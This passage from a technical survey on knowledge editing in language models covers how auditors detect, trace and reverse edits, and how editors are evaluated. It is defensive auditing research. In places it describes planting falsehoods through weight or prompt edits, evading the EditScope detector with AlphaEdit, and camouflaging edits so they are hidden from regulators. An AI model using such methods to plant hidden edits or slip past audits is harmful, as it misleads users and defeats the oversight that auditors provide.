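It also requires the auditor to have such a list and to know which editor to look for. Knowing some of the actual edits is less important, because an auditor can make practice edits to a public model and train a classifier on those. Classifiers trained on edits to the original GPT-J and GPT2-XL worked about as well on instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Detection was harder when the dataset also changed. ROME edits remained detectable, with F1 scores between 83% and 91%, but for MALMEN a classifier trained on zsRE scored only 25.9% on CounterFact with GPT-J and 6.8% with GPT2-XL.

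An auditor who correctly detects an edit still doesn't know whether it is harmful, because the correction to the chancellor's name and a planted falsehood both count as "edited". *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) tries to distinguish one benign type of edit from five malicious ones, and the malicious types from each other. Its eight baseline classifiers, some of them for closed models, did reasonably well and transferred to new domains to some extent, but the paper concludes that they are still some way from identifying the types accurately.

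### Recovering the new answer from the weights

EditScope, which Youssef and colleagues developed in their work on tracing, needs no list of suspicious facts. It takes an edited matrix and tries to produce the new answer, without the edit prompt. The method treats the matrix as the input to the model:

1. Put an edited matrix in its usual place in the model.
2. Give the model five invented tokens instead of a question. They are the same for every matrix and have no meaning.
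3. Train the other weights in that layer until the model responds with the new answer that belongs to the matrix.
4. Repeat this for many matrices, each with a different edit, so that the layer learns to extract the answer from whichever matrix is in place.

If the training succeeds, a matrix that contains the chancellor edit should make the model respond to the meaningless tokens with "Friedrich Merz".

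Youssef and colleagues trained on 600 matrices, each with a single CounterFact edit, from 20 relations such as a person's native language. They tested on 300 other matrices from those relations and on 330 from 11 relations that the training had not included. For ROME and r-ROME, accuracy ranged from 88.5% to 99.7% on the familiar relations and from 85.5% to 99.7% on the new ones, depending on the model. Other editors gave more varied results:

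| Editor | Model | Familiar relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| r-ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

EditScope works so well on ROME because ROME makes the new answer far more prominent than an ordinary fact. According to Youssef and colleagues, EditScope fails on AlphaEdit because AlphaEdit avoids this kind of overfitting. An attacker could therefore evade EditScope by using AlphaEdit. EditScope handles MEND edits easily, but the DEED classifier often fails on them, so an auditor has reason to use both.

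The high scores may partly reflect the dataset. CounterFact uses only 749 different objects, so many test answers could also have appeared in training. Accuracy fell slightly on a second dataset, which was built from the knowledge base YAGO and has longer answers.

A more serious difficulty is obtaining the 600 training matrices. An auditor needs access to the weights and must also make hundreds of edits to the same model with the same editor. Youssef and colleagues made theirs in the clean model, which they assume the auditor doesn't have. An auditor who did have it could subtract it from the suspect model and study the difference directly. Without it, the auditor would have to make the training edits on top of the suspect model, and the tracing experiments don't cover that case. They also cover only one edit at a time, and EditScope produces only one answer even if a matrix holds 50 edits.

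Even a correctly recovered answer is only part of the edit. "Friedrich Merz" could be the new answer to a question about Germany's chancellor or about the leader of the CDU. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier to predict the relation from the edited matrix. On Llama 3, its accuracy was 92% with two candidate relations but only 27% with 30, where random guessing gave about 4%. On GPT2-XL, its accuracy with 30 candidates was 65%. The auditor would then have to find the subject by asking the model about likely ones.

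The same work gives two ways to look for an edit or its location. ROME pushes most rows of a GPT model's matrix in the same direction, so the rows become much more alike and the edited layer stands out. In Llama 3, about half the rows move one way and half the other, so this sign disappears. The second method removes the largest components of a matrix, up to 15, and counts how many different continuations the model gives for the same text. On 100 Wikipedia passages, GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. In Llama 3 the gap was smaller (1.84 compared with 1.36). Youssef and colleagues use these components mainly to reverse edits and don't turn the averages into a detector with a known error rate.

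An auditor who has the update itself can recover more than one who has only the edited weights. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that updates leak the data behind an edit. If a developer has used editing to erase private information, an attacker could reconstruct that information from the published update. Regulators could use the same technique to check whether an update contains only the corrections that the developer claims, and the paper suggests making "edit auditability" a standard compliance requirement. It also offers developers a way to camouflage their edits against attackers, but this would presumably hide the edits from regulators too.

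Holmov and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT edits to different facts depend on the same subset of the edited weights. They suggest, as a direction for future defences, that a detector could focus on that subset, so an auditor would not need to know which fact to ask about.

### Edits hidden in the prompt

An in-context edit does not change the weights, and a user who accesses the model through an online service may not see the full prompt. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, tried to detect such edits from the ten highest next-token probabilities, which some commercial services provide. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 1,000 questions with an IKE edit in front of them and 1,000 without. Its F1 score was 86% on GPT2-XL and 83% on both GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B.

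The comparison was easier than the one an auditor would face. The unedited prompts contained only a question and averaged about eight tokens, while the edited prompts averaged 877 because IKE adds many demonstrations. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize any long prompt that contains the answer. Most deployed systems add instructions to every query, and many add retrieved documents, so a fair test would add harmless context of similar length to the unedited prompts.

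The old answer often remains close to the surface. In GPT-J, more than 60% of the original top answers were still among the ten most probable after the edit. Youssef and colleagues used this to reverse the edits with what they call reversal tokens, which go between the hidden edit and the user's question. A reversal token has a vector of its own and no meaning in any language. With *e* for the hidden edit, *q* for the question and *r* for the token, they tune the vector to minimize

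$$\mathcal{L}(r) = D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid e, r, q)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid q)\big) + D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid r, q)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

The first term trains the token to make the model answer as if it had received only the question, without the edit. The second trains the token to have no effect when there is no edit.

One token restored the original answer in 82% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B and 79% on GPT-J, averaged over five training runs. Ten tokens raised this to 84% and 83%. On GPT2-XL, one token restored an average of 58%, with large differences between runs. The tokens also changed 9% to 15% of answers when the prompt contained no edit, so Youssef and colleagues suggest using them only after a detector has flagged a possible edit.

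Ordinary words would be more convenient than tuned tokens, because a user could type them into any service, but they mostly failed. The start-of-text marker did restore 76% of answers in GPT2-XL and 61% in GPT-J, but nothing from Llama's vocabulary restored even 1%. The tuned tokens require access to the model's internals, and whoever has that access can usually read the full prompt anyway. Asking the operator for the prompt is likely to be more useful to an outside auditor than trying to infer its contents.

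### Detecting malicious edits in 2026

Running a suspect model on standard benchmarks reveals very little about whether it has been edited. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) inserted misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour into several models and measured what else changed. After five ROME edits that inserted misinformation, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 85.2% to 83.9% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Differences this small could easily come from ordinary fine-tuning.

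An auditor can learn more from questions close to the edited facts. On that model, ROME left only 42% of the answers in the same benchmark's locality test unchanged. An auditor with some idea of which facts were edited could check whether answers to related questions had changed, but would need the base model's answers for comparison.

Mao and colleagues also trained a DEED-style classifier on malicious edits to GPT2-XL. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, and it could detect IKE edits from the output probabilities alone. But each editor needed its own training data, and the classifiers did not generalize well to editors they had not seen. DEED had the same limitation in 2024, and it remained in 2026 even on a small model from 2019. An auditor could train one classifier for every published editor and run them all, but each would add false alarms, and together they might still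 miss an attacker who used an unpublished method.

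## Can one edit be removed without disturbing the rest?

An operator may want to withdraw an edit because it was a mistake or because an auditor has traced it to an attacker. Undoing the edit can mean three different things. Let S(e₁, …, eₙ) be the system after *n* edits, applied in that order, and let eᵢ be the edit to withdraw.

- Full restoration brings back S(), the base model with no edits at all.
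- Selective removal gives questions about the withdrawn fact the base model's answers again, while the other edits keep working.
- Exact removal brings the system to S(e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₊₁, …, eₙ), the state it would have reached if nobody had ever made edit eᵢ.

Selective removal concerns only the edited facts, while exact removal covers every query, including those nobody thinks to test. The table shows what each would require if the operator has kept complete records.

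| Editor | Full restoration | Selective removal | Exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | empty the cache | delete the line | delete the line |
| GRACE | discard the codebook | delete the entry, if no other edit shares it | replay the log of edits |
| WISE | discard the side memory | rebuild the side memory | rebuild it with the same masks and random seeds |
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | reload the original weights | edit the fact back, with some damage | replay the remaining edits on the original weights |

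### Deleting a line of text

Adding an edit to SERAC changes only the cache. If the operator deletes the line about Merz, the cache and the answer to every query are the same as if that edit had never been made. The other lines keep their scores, and their edits keep working. If the operator deletes all the lines, the base model answers every query.

KEDAS stores each edit in three forms, and the operator has to delete all of them. Deleting an edit also doesn't restore an earlier one that it overwrote. Suppose the operator stored a line about Scholz in 2023, because the base model still answered "Angela Merkel", and replaced it with the Merz line in 2025. Deleting the Merz line brings back "Angela Merkel", although without the 2025 edit the answer would have been "Olaf Scholz". Exact removal therefore requires the earlier version of the cache.

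Deleting a line can also expose a routing mistake. Once a line about Germany's president is gone, the line about the chancellor may score highest for questions about the president, and SERAC will use it if that score is at least 0.5. The base model's answer then doesn't return, but the removal is still exact, because SERAC would have used the chancellor line for those questions if the president line had never been added.

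Removing an edit from SoLA is almost as easy as removing one from a text memory. Each edit has its own frozen adapter, so deleting that adapter and its key leaves the other edits unchanged. Removing an edit from MEMOIR is harder, because deleting its saved mask stops the router from selecting it but leaves the edit's values in columns that other edits use.

### Deleting a GRACE entry

GRACE doesn't change the base weights, so discarding the codebook completely restores the base model. Deleting a single entry may not undo all the effects of its edit, because adding an edit can change the radius of an older entry.

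Suppose the codebook has an entry for "Friedrich Merz" at position 0 with a radius of 3. The operator adds a correction about Germany's president at position 2. The two answers conflict and the positions are close, so GRACE sets both radii to half the distance, which is 1. Later the operator deletes the correction about the president, but the Merz entry keeps its radius of 1.

| Query | Before the president edit | After it | After deleting it |
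|---|---|---|---|
| the chancellor, close wording (0.5) | Merz | Merz | Merz |
| the chancellor, distant wording (−2) | Merz | base model's answer | base model's answer |
| the president (2) | Merz | Steinmeier | base model's answer |

The query at −2 lies on the opposite side of the Merz entry from the president edit. It stopped getting the right answer when the radius shrank, and deleting the president edit doesn't fix that. Exact removal would fix it by returning the radius to 3, but would also bring back the wrong answer to the question about the president. Here an operator has to choose between exact and selective removal, because no single state of the codebook provides both.

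The codebook stores only the current radius, so the operator can restore the earlier radius of 3 only from a log. Even then, later edits may have depended on the smaller radius. Suppose the starting radius is 1 and, after the split, somebody adds an edit with a third answer at −2.5. The Merz entry now reaches only to −1, so GRACE adds a separate entry with radius 1. If the Merz entry had kept its radius of 3, GRACE would have split the two entries and given each a radius of 1.25. Restoring the Merz radius alone would therefore produce a different codebook from the one that would have existed without the president edit.

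The reliable method is to replay the log from the withdrawn edit onwards. This should take little compute in GRACE. The keys come from the layer below the codebook, so earlier edits don't affect them, and the operator can reuse the saved keys and values. The operator needs to train a new value only when an edit that used to share an entry now needs its own.

Shared entries cause a second problem. Suppose the starting radius is 1, and an edit at 0 is followed by an edit at 1.5 with the same answer. The two edits share an entry at 0 with a radius of 2, so deleting that entry to withdraw the first edit also removes the second. If only the second edit had been made, GRACE would have created an entry at 1.5 covering 0.5 to 2.5, but the codebook has no such entry after the deletion. Hartvigsen and colleagues' algorithm for maintaining the codebook can add, expand and split entries, but it has no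 step for deleting one.

### Rebuilding a WISE memory

An operator can also restore the base model under WISE by discarding the side memory and sending every query to the original matrix. Removing one edit is much harder, because each shard holds many edits in the same numbers and merging the shards discards information. In the earlier merge example, one shard changed a matrix entry by +0.4 and another changed it by −0.1, and TIES kept only the +0.4. If the operator removes the first shard's edits by subtracting 0.4, the net change to the entry is 0, but without that shard it would have been −0.1.

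The shared threshold has to change as well. In the example with scores of 26, 22 and 11, the correction about a magazine had lowered the threshold from 22 to 11. Withdrawing that correction should raise the threshold back to 22, but WISE only lowers it. The operator could look up the old score, but that score was measured on the side memory before later training changed it.

The operator can fix both problems by training a fresh copy of the original matrix on the remaining edits. The removal is exact only if the order, masks and random seeds match those of the first run. Different masks would still produce a usable memory of the same edits, but that memory might answer some queries differently.

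### Why subtracting a weight update fails

A weight editor overwrites the original matrix, so fully restoring it requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Reloading the checkpoint brings back the exact base model, including all its old errors.

It is tempting to remove a single edit by subtracting its update. In the two-edit example, the first update was [1, 0], the second was [−0.64, −0.48], and the matrix ended up as [0.36, −0.48]. Subtracting the first update gives

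$$[0.36,\,-0.48] - [1,\,0] = [-0.64,\,-0.48]$$

The second edit has key (0.8, 0.6) and target 0, but its output is now −0.64 × 0.8 − 0.48 × 0.6 = −0.8. The first edit isn't properly undone either, because its key now gives −0.64 instead of the base model's 0.

The subtraction fails because the second update depended on the first. The first edit had raised the output for the second key to 0.8, and the second update brought it back to 0. Without the first edit, that output would already have been 0 and the second edit would have changed nothing, so exact removal should give [0, 0].

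Subtraction does work for the most recent edit. Subtracting the second update leaves [1, 0], the matrix after the first. An operator who saved every update can therefore undo edits in reverse order, apart from small rounding errors. To remove an older edit this way, the operator has to undo all the later edits, subtract the old one, and then make the later edits again.

### Replaying the other edits

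Starting from the checkpoint gives the same result with less bookkeeping. The operator loads the original weights, leaves out the withdrawn edit and reapplies the others in their original order. In the example, this means applying only the second edit to [0, 0], which correctly leaves [0, 0]. For a MEMIT batch, the operator repeats the whole batch without the withdrawn fact. With AlphaEdit, the operator also has to rebuild the running total of earlier keys, because that total affected every later update.

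Replay is exact only if the operator can reproduce the original procedure. That requires the list of edits with their prompts, the settings, the code version, and the random prefixes ROME used to compute its keys. If the operator also fine-tuned the model, they have to repeat that training at the same place in the sequence.

The computing time grows with the number of edits to repeat. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured an average of 0.64 seconds per ROME edit on GPT2-XL. At that speed, removing the first of 1,392 edits and replaying the other 1,391 would take about 15 minutes. Larger models take longer. Intermediate checkpoints save time when the withdrawn edit is recent, because the operator can start from the last checkpoint before it, but they save little when the edit is near the start. Each checkpoint needs little storage because it only has to include the edited matrix. For a matrix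 with 67 million entries at two bytes each, that is about 134 megabytes per layer.

Replay recalculates every later update, so an edit that worked before might now fail. Earlier test results no longer apply to the new weights, and testing the model again may take more work than the replay itself.

### Editing the fact back

An operator who knows the old answer can skip the replay and make a counter-edit, a new edit in the opposite direction. In the two-edit example, the counter-edit for the first fact has key (1, 0) and target 0. It changes the matrix from [0.36, −0.48] to [0, −0.48]. The first key gives 0 again, but the output for the second edit moves from 0 to −0.288. This does less damage than subtraction, but the matrix is still not [0, 0].

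Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tested counter-edits, which apply the same editor again with the old and new answers swapped, on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They tested ROME, MEMIT and FT-L, which fine-tunes a single layer. They measured each model in its original state, after a CounterFact edit (a batch of edits for MEMIT), and after the counter-edit, then reset the model before the next case.

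The table gives the share of prompts for which the model preferred the old answer to the new one after the counter-edit. The last two columns give the share of neighbouring questions for which it preferred the correct answer.

| Editor and model | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours after the edit | Neighbours after the counter-edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.9% | 96.1% | 75.6% | 78.4% |
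| ROME, GPT-J | 99.9% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 98.9% | 96.2% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.7% | 98.3% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| FT-L, GPT-J | 100% | 99.5% | 10.2% | 99.3% |

The old answer nearly always came back, but these scores don't show that the model returned to its original state. The tables omit the original model's scores, and a counter-edit can leave a model giving the old answer a higher probability than it did before any editing.

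FT-L's jump from 10.2% to 99.3% on the neighbouring questions may mean that the counter-edit spread the old answer as widely as the first edit had spread the new one. For example, one edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and the neighbouring questions were about other French speakers, such as Léon Blum. A model that answered "French" to every such question would get them all right. Perplexity supports this reading, because its median was 2% above the original after the FT-L edit and 8% above it after the counter-edit, so the model had moved further from its starting point.

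ROME and MEMIT usually changed perplexity by well under 1%. But the same four of the 1,000 ROME edits made both models collapse. Their subjects were Chicago, Arthur, Moscow and Bay. Caddeo and colleagues suspect that geographical relations caused the collapses. A likelier cause is that each prompt begins with a one-word subject, a pattern that also broke GPT-2 XL when Benz and colleagues edited it to place China in Antarctica. Counter-edits didn't repair the models. The one for Arthur raised average perplexity from about 28,000 to almost 18 million. Reloading a pre-edit checkpoint would have fixed all four cases.

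The study tests only single rounds of editing and counter-editing. Each counter-edit was meant to reverse every fact edited in the first step, including whole batches in the MEMIT runs, so the study doesn't measure how removing one edit affects others that should stay. Even in this easy case, Caddeo and colleagues conclude that the counter-edit does not completely reverse the original edit.

### Reversal without the original weights

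An auditor may have neither a checkpoint nor a list of edits. In their work on tracing, Youssef and colleagues also tried to recover the base model's answers from the edited matrix alone. Their method needs no training and no information about the edit. It begins with a singular value decomposition, which writes the edited matrix W′ as a sum of rank-one matrices:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

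Here *r* is the rank of the matrix, and each σᵢ gives the size of its component. ROME's update is also a rank-one matrix, and often a very large one, so it should lie close to one of the first few components. In GPT2-XL, the cosine similarity between the update and the first component was 0.98. The bottom-rank approximation drops the first *k* components and keeps the rest:

$$\tilde W^{(r,k)} = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

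Youssef and colleagues tested this on 310 ROME edits, each in its own copy of the model. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token was the same as before the edit.

| Model | Reversed with k = 1 | Best result | k for the best result | New answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
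| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

In Llama 3, several components share the update, which explains why removing only the first achieves so little.

The last column shows that the method is better at removing the new answer than at recovering the old one. In Llama 3, about 13% of the prompts received neither answer. Some misses are harmless, such as "footballer" in place of "soccer player" in GPT2-XL. Others are new errors. For example, an edit had changed the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium, and after the reversal Llama 3 put him in the United States. The probabilities of other words also remained somewhat different from the base model's, although the average KL divergence fell from 10.07 to 0.60 in Llama 3 and from 8.99 to about 1.6 in Qwen2.5.

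Other editors spread their changes over more components. For MEMIT, the best reversal rate was 54.9% on Qwen2.5 and 74.8% on Mistral-7B. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3 it was 64%, and only after Youssef and colleagues had removed 2,162 components. They chose how many components to remove by comparing the answers with the base model's, which an auditor without that model can't do. The number matters little for ROME on GPT2-XL, where removing anywhere from 3 to 15 components reversed at least 90% of the edits, but for MEND on GPT-J the rate fell from 71% with one component removed to 11% with two.

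Bottom-rank reversal is meant to restore the original model fully, and it removes wanted edits along with unwanted ones. After a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits, it restored 59% of the base model's answers in GPT-J and 47% in Qwen2.5. An operator would then have to redo all the wanted edits on a matrix that still differs from the original.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues reverse edits by setting some of the edited weights to zero. They train a mask K, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix Ŵ, and replace the matrix with Ŵ ⊙ K. One mask has to work for all edits. For ROME, they trained it on 3,000 matrices, each with a different CounterFact edit, and tested it on 1,700 new edits from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts at once and masked one of the edited layers. Training favors masks that make the old answer more probable than the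 new one, remove few weights, and keep the model's output close to the original's.

The results on new edits were:

| Editor and model | Weights removed | Old answer beats the new one | Top answer same as base model's | Perplexity: base, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
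| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

The mask repaired some of the damage ROME had done to GPT-2 XL. In other cases it did further damage, most clearly in Llama 3.2 after MEMIT, where perplexity rose from 10.8 to 12.5. Such damage can be expected because a zero in the mask deletes the whole weight, including the part that was there before the edit, so the mask can't return a matrix to its original values even when it restores the answers.

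The mask also depends on the base model, because its training uses that model's outputs. Somebody with the base model could train a mask and give it to an auditor who has only an edited copy, but for a public model it would be simpler to share the original weights. The mask doesn't distinguish between edits, so it removes good ones too, and it makes them harder to restore. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active during new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

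### Reversing only the chosen edits

Jiang and colleagues try to remove selected edits under the same conditions, without the original weights or the editing history. The auditor has to know which facts to reverse and supply a prompt for each, but does not know what the other edits are.

Their method starts from the same decomposition as bottom-rank reversal, but it doesn't discard whole components. It takes the largest 512 (256 for GPT2-XL) and attaches a gate, a number between 0 and 1, to every entry of their vectors. With U, Σ and V for the large components and W_res for the rest of the matrix, the new weights are

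$$W_{rev} = W_{res} + (U \odot G_u)\,\Sigma\,(V \odot G_v)^{T}$$

A gate near 1 leaves its entry almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 nearly removes it. The method also rescales each vector to its original length. Training adjusts the gates so that the model's answers to the chosen prompts match those of a reference model, the edited model with all the large components removed. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the subject's last, where ROME and MEMIT write their edits. The hope is that different edits depend on different entries, so the gates can suppress one edit and spare the others.

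Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to each model and then reversed 50 of them. They compared the reversed facts with the base model's answers and the remaining 50 with the edited model's. This tests selective removal but not exact removal, which would require a comparison with a model that had received only the remaining 50 edits. They also tried a simpler method, using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the reference model's answers. The results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, averaged over two runs, were:

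| Original editor | Remaining edits unchanged: gates | Remaining edits unchanged: re-editing | Base answer restored: gates | Base answer restored: re-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 84% | 91% | 76% | 76% |
| MEMIT | 55% | 77% | 59% | 59% |
| AlphaEdit | 57% | 79% | 50% | 51% |

Jiang and colleagues used rephrased prompts, for which 21% to 28% of the answers already matched the base model's before any reversal, and this gave both re-editing and the gates an advantage. On this dataset, re-editing restored as many answers as the gates and did less harm to the other edits. The gates often did better on zsRE. With MEMIT edits to Mistral-7B, they left 85% of the remaining answers unchanged, compared with 56% for re-editing, and both methods restored nearly all the chosen facts.

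Reversing a single edit was usually easier. In LLaMA2-7B with ROME edits, the gates restored the base model's answer in 86% of cases and left 93% of the other edits' answers unchanged. But in GPT-J with MEMIT edits, they restored the base model's answer in only 40% of cases, barely more than the 35% that already matched it. They also changed about 40% of the answers for the other 99 edits. The reference model matched the base model on only 40% of these prompts, so it was a poor training target for the gates.

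The original edit prompts were a harder test, because the gates had been trained only on rephrased versions. Reversing 50 ROME edits on CounterFact restored the base model's answer for 59% of these prompts in GPT2-XL, 49% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Llama 3. An auditor who tested only the wording used for the reversal would overestimate how much of the edit was gone.

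## Do edits reach the right queries and leave the rest of the model intact?

An edit should change only the answers within its scope. In a memory-based editor, this depends on the router, which can miss queries the edit covers or apply the edit to queries it doesn't.

### How often SERAC's router was wrong

Mitchell and colleagues measured the accuracy of SERAC's scope classifier and counterfactual model separately, so their results show which one caused the errors. The hard in-scope questions were true-or-false questions and reversed ones, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?"

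| Query | Classifier correct, question answering | Classifier correct, fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the scope, easy | 98.5% | 90.9% (easy and hard together) |
| Inside the scope, hard | 85.5% | |
| Outside the scope, easy | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Outside the scope, hard | 96.7% | 70.6% |

The classifier wrongly rejected 14.5% of the hard in-scope questions, and each rejection is a bypass. The counterfactual model got 1.3% of hard in-scope questions wrong. Most failures on hard questions therefore came from misjudging whether the edit applied, not from working out its effect.

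In fact-checking, the classifier wrongly applied an edit to 29.4% of the hard out-of-scope claims. These claims can be very close to the stored text. For example, one stored statement covers a football conference's Super Bowl record from 1995 to 2018, and the out-of-scope claim covers 1995 to 2017. The question about Germany's chancellor in 2023 is difficult for the same reason.

These errors are hard to see in averages. SERAC changed only 5.1% of the answers over all out-of-scope claims, easy and hard. An auditor would need separate results for the hard cases and would need to know how the testers chose them.

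### Comparing editors after 1,000 edits

In the WISE paper, Wang and colleagues compared editors from different families on Llama-2-7B. After 1,000 zsRE edits, the scores were:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
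| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FT-EWC | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| DEFER | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

GRACE kept nearly all its edits but applied them to only 8% of rephrased questions. FT-EWC, a form of fine-tuning that penalizes changes to important weights, learned most of the edits and applied them to rephrased questions, but it also changed 92% of unrelated answers. After a single edit, ROME had scored 0.85 on the edit itself, 0.80 on rephrasings and 0.99 on leaving unrelated answers unchanged, so testing one edit at a time would not have revealed its collapse after more edits.

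MEMIT's two rows differ only in whether MEMIT applied the edits together or in sequence. The batch result is respectable, but an operator who learns of corrections one by one can get it only by starting again from the original weights for each new correction.

Wang and colleagues tested DEFER, a variant of SERAC from the GRACE paper, but not SERAC itself, so DEFER's poor result does not show that SERAC fails after 1,000 edits. Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC with up to 75 edits and saw almost no decline.

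The perfect locality scores again come from easy out-of-scope questions.

### Why earlier success rates were too high

Many papers, including the one on WISE, scored their editors with a shortcut called teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once over the whole text. The model therefore predicts each word of the answer from the question and the correct earlier words.

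Suppose the chancellor edit has failed and the model would still write "Olaf Scholz". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first name wrong, but the evaluator then supplies "Friedrich" and has the model predict the next word. Many models would guess "Merz" from the first name alone. A model that does so scores 50% if each name is one token and the evaluator scores token by token, even though users would still see "Olaf Scholz".

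When a model answers a user's question, it builds on its own earlier tokens, so a wrong first token usually leads to a wrong answer. Tests that use teacher forcing instead supply the correct earlier tokens at each step. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), which introduced a test set of everyday questions called QAEdit, compared the two methods and kept the rest of the test the same. Reliability fell for every editor when the model had to write its own answer, and it fell most for the editors that were already weakest. Teacher forcing therefore raises all scores and makes bad editors look closer to good ones.

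Ren and colleagues avoided teacher forcing and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judge the answers. They checked 250 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 96% of them. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B after sequential editing with the full zsRE set, which has more than 1,000 edits. For comparison, it includes SCR, the retrieval method that uses the base model to confirm which stored statement is relevant.

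| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.6% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 46.4% |

WISE did no better than the unedited model. On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, its reliability was 8.2%, compared with 77% in the WISE paper, and GRACE's was 49.0%, compared with 93%. Teacher forcing may not explain all of the gap, because the model version and the number of edits also differed. He et al. argue that WISE is poorly suited to free generation because it corrects individual tokens. Ren et al. did not retest MEMIT in one large batch, so it is unknown whether it would still score 0.69.

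The order in which the editors failed is also useful to an auditor. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROME's reliability was 73% after 10 edits and 2% after 50. MEMIT's reliability was still 71% after 500 edits but fell to 0% after 1,000. MEMIT's other three scores were no lower at 500 edits than at the start, so a test at that point would have given no warning of the collapse. AlphaEdit's reliability declined gradually, from 83% after one edit to 74% after 1,000.

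### Locality depends on which neighbours are tested

Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the base model, but their main locality scores appear to count agreement with reference answers. The unedited model scored 14.3%, when it would have scored 100% if compared with its own answers. A second test in the same paper follows the definition more closely by measuring the share of answers to unrelated queries that exactly match the base model's. After sequential editing, this share was 100% for GRACE, 67% for WISE, 46% for SCR, 1.3% for AlphaEdit and 0% for ROME.

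Some of those changes may be only in wording. But when SCR finds no relevant statement, it gives the base model only the question, so most of the changed answers probably come from SCR treating an irrelevant statement as relevant. SCR had the best score on every measure in the last table, yet it changed more than half of the answers it should have left alone.

Medical images provide harder neighbours. Zhu and colleagues edited models that answer questions about scans, and wrote their own evaluation code to avoid the teacher forcing built into existing editing libraries. They tested MEND, GRACE, BalancEdit and LoRA. BalancEdit resembles GRACE but sets each entry's radius using a rephrased question and a blank image. They used LoRA as ordinary fine-tuning, with no router. The ranges below cover four medical models after sequential editing.

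| Test | MEND | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question answered correctly | 9–31% | 33–54% | 60–72% | 58–98% |
| Same image, question reworded | 19–27% | 15–39% | 48–59% | 62–77% |
| Same image, different question: correct answer kept | 14–57% | 33–67% | 55–77% | 3–11% |
| Same finding, alongside others | 4–10% | 6–26% | 22–31% | 34–68% |

GRACE had perfect locality on unrelated text questions, but here it lost at least a third of the correct answers to other questions about the same image, and LoRA lost about nine in ten. GRACE's reliability is low for an editor that stores separate entries. Zhu and colleagues describe GRACE as merging nearby edits and continuing to train the shared entry, which may have overwritten some of the edits.

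Zhu and colleagues edited only answers about brain and lung scans, then looked at how the models' internal representations shifted. LoRA also shifted the representations of abdomen and heart scans, while BalancEdit shifted almost none outside the two edited topics.

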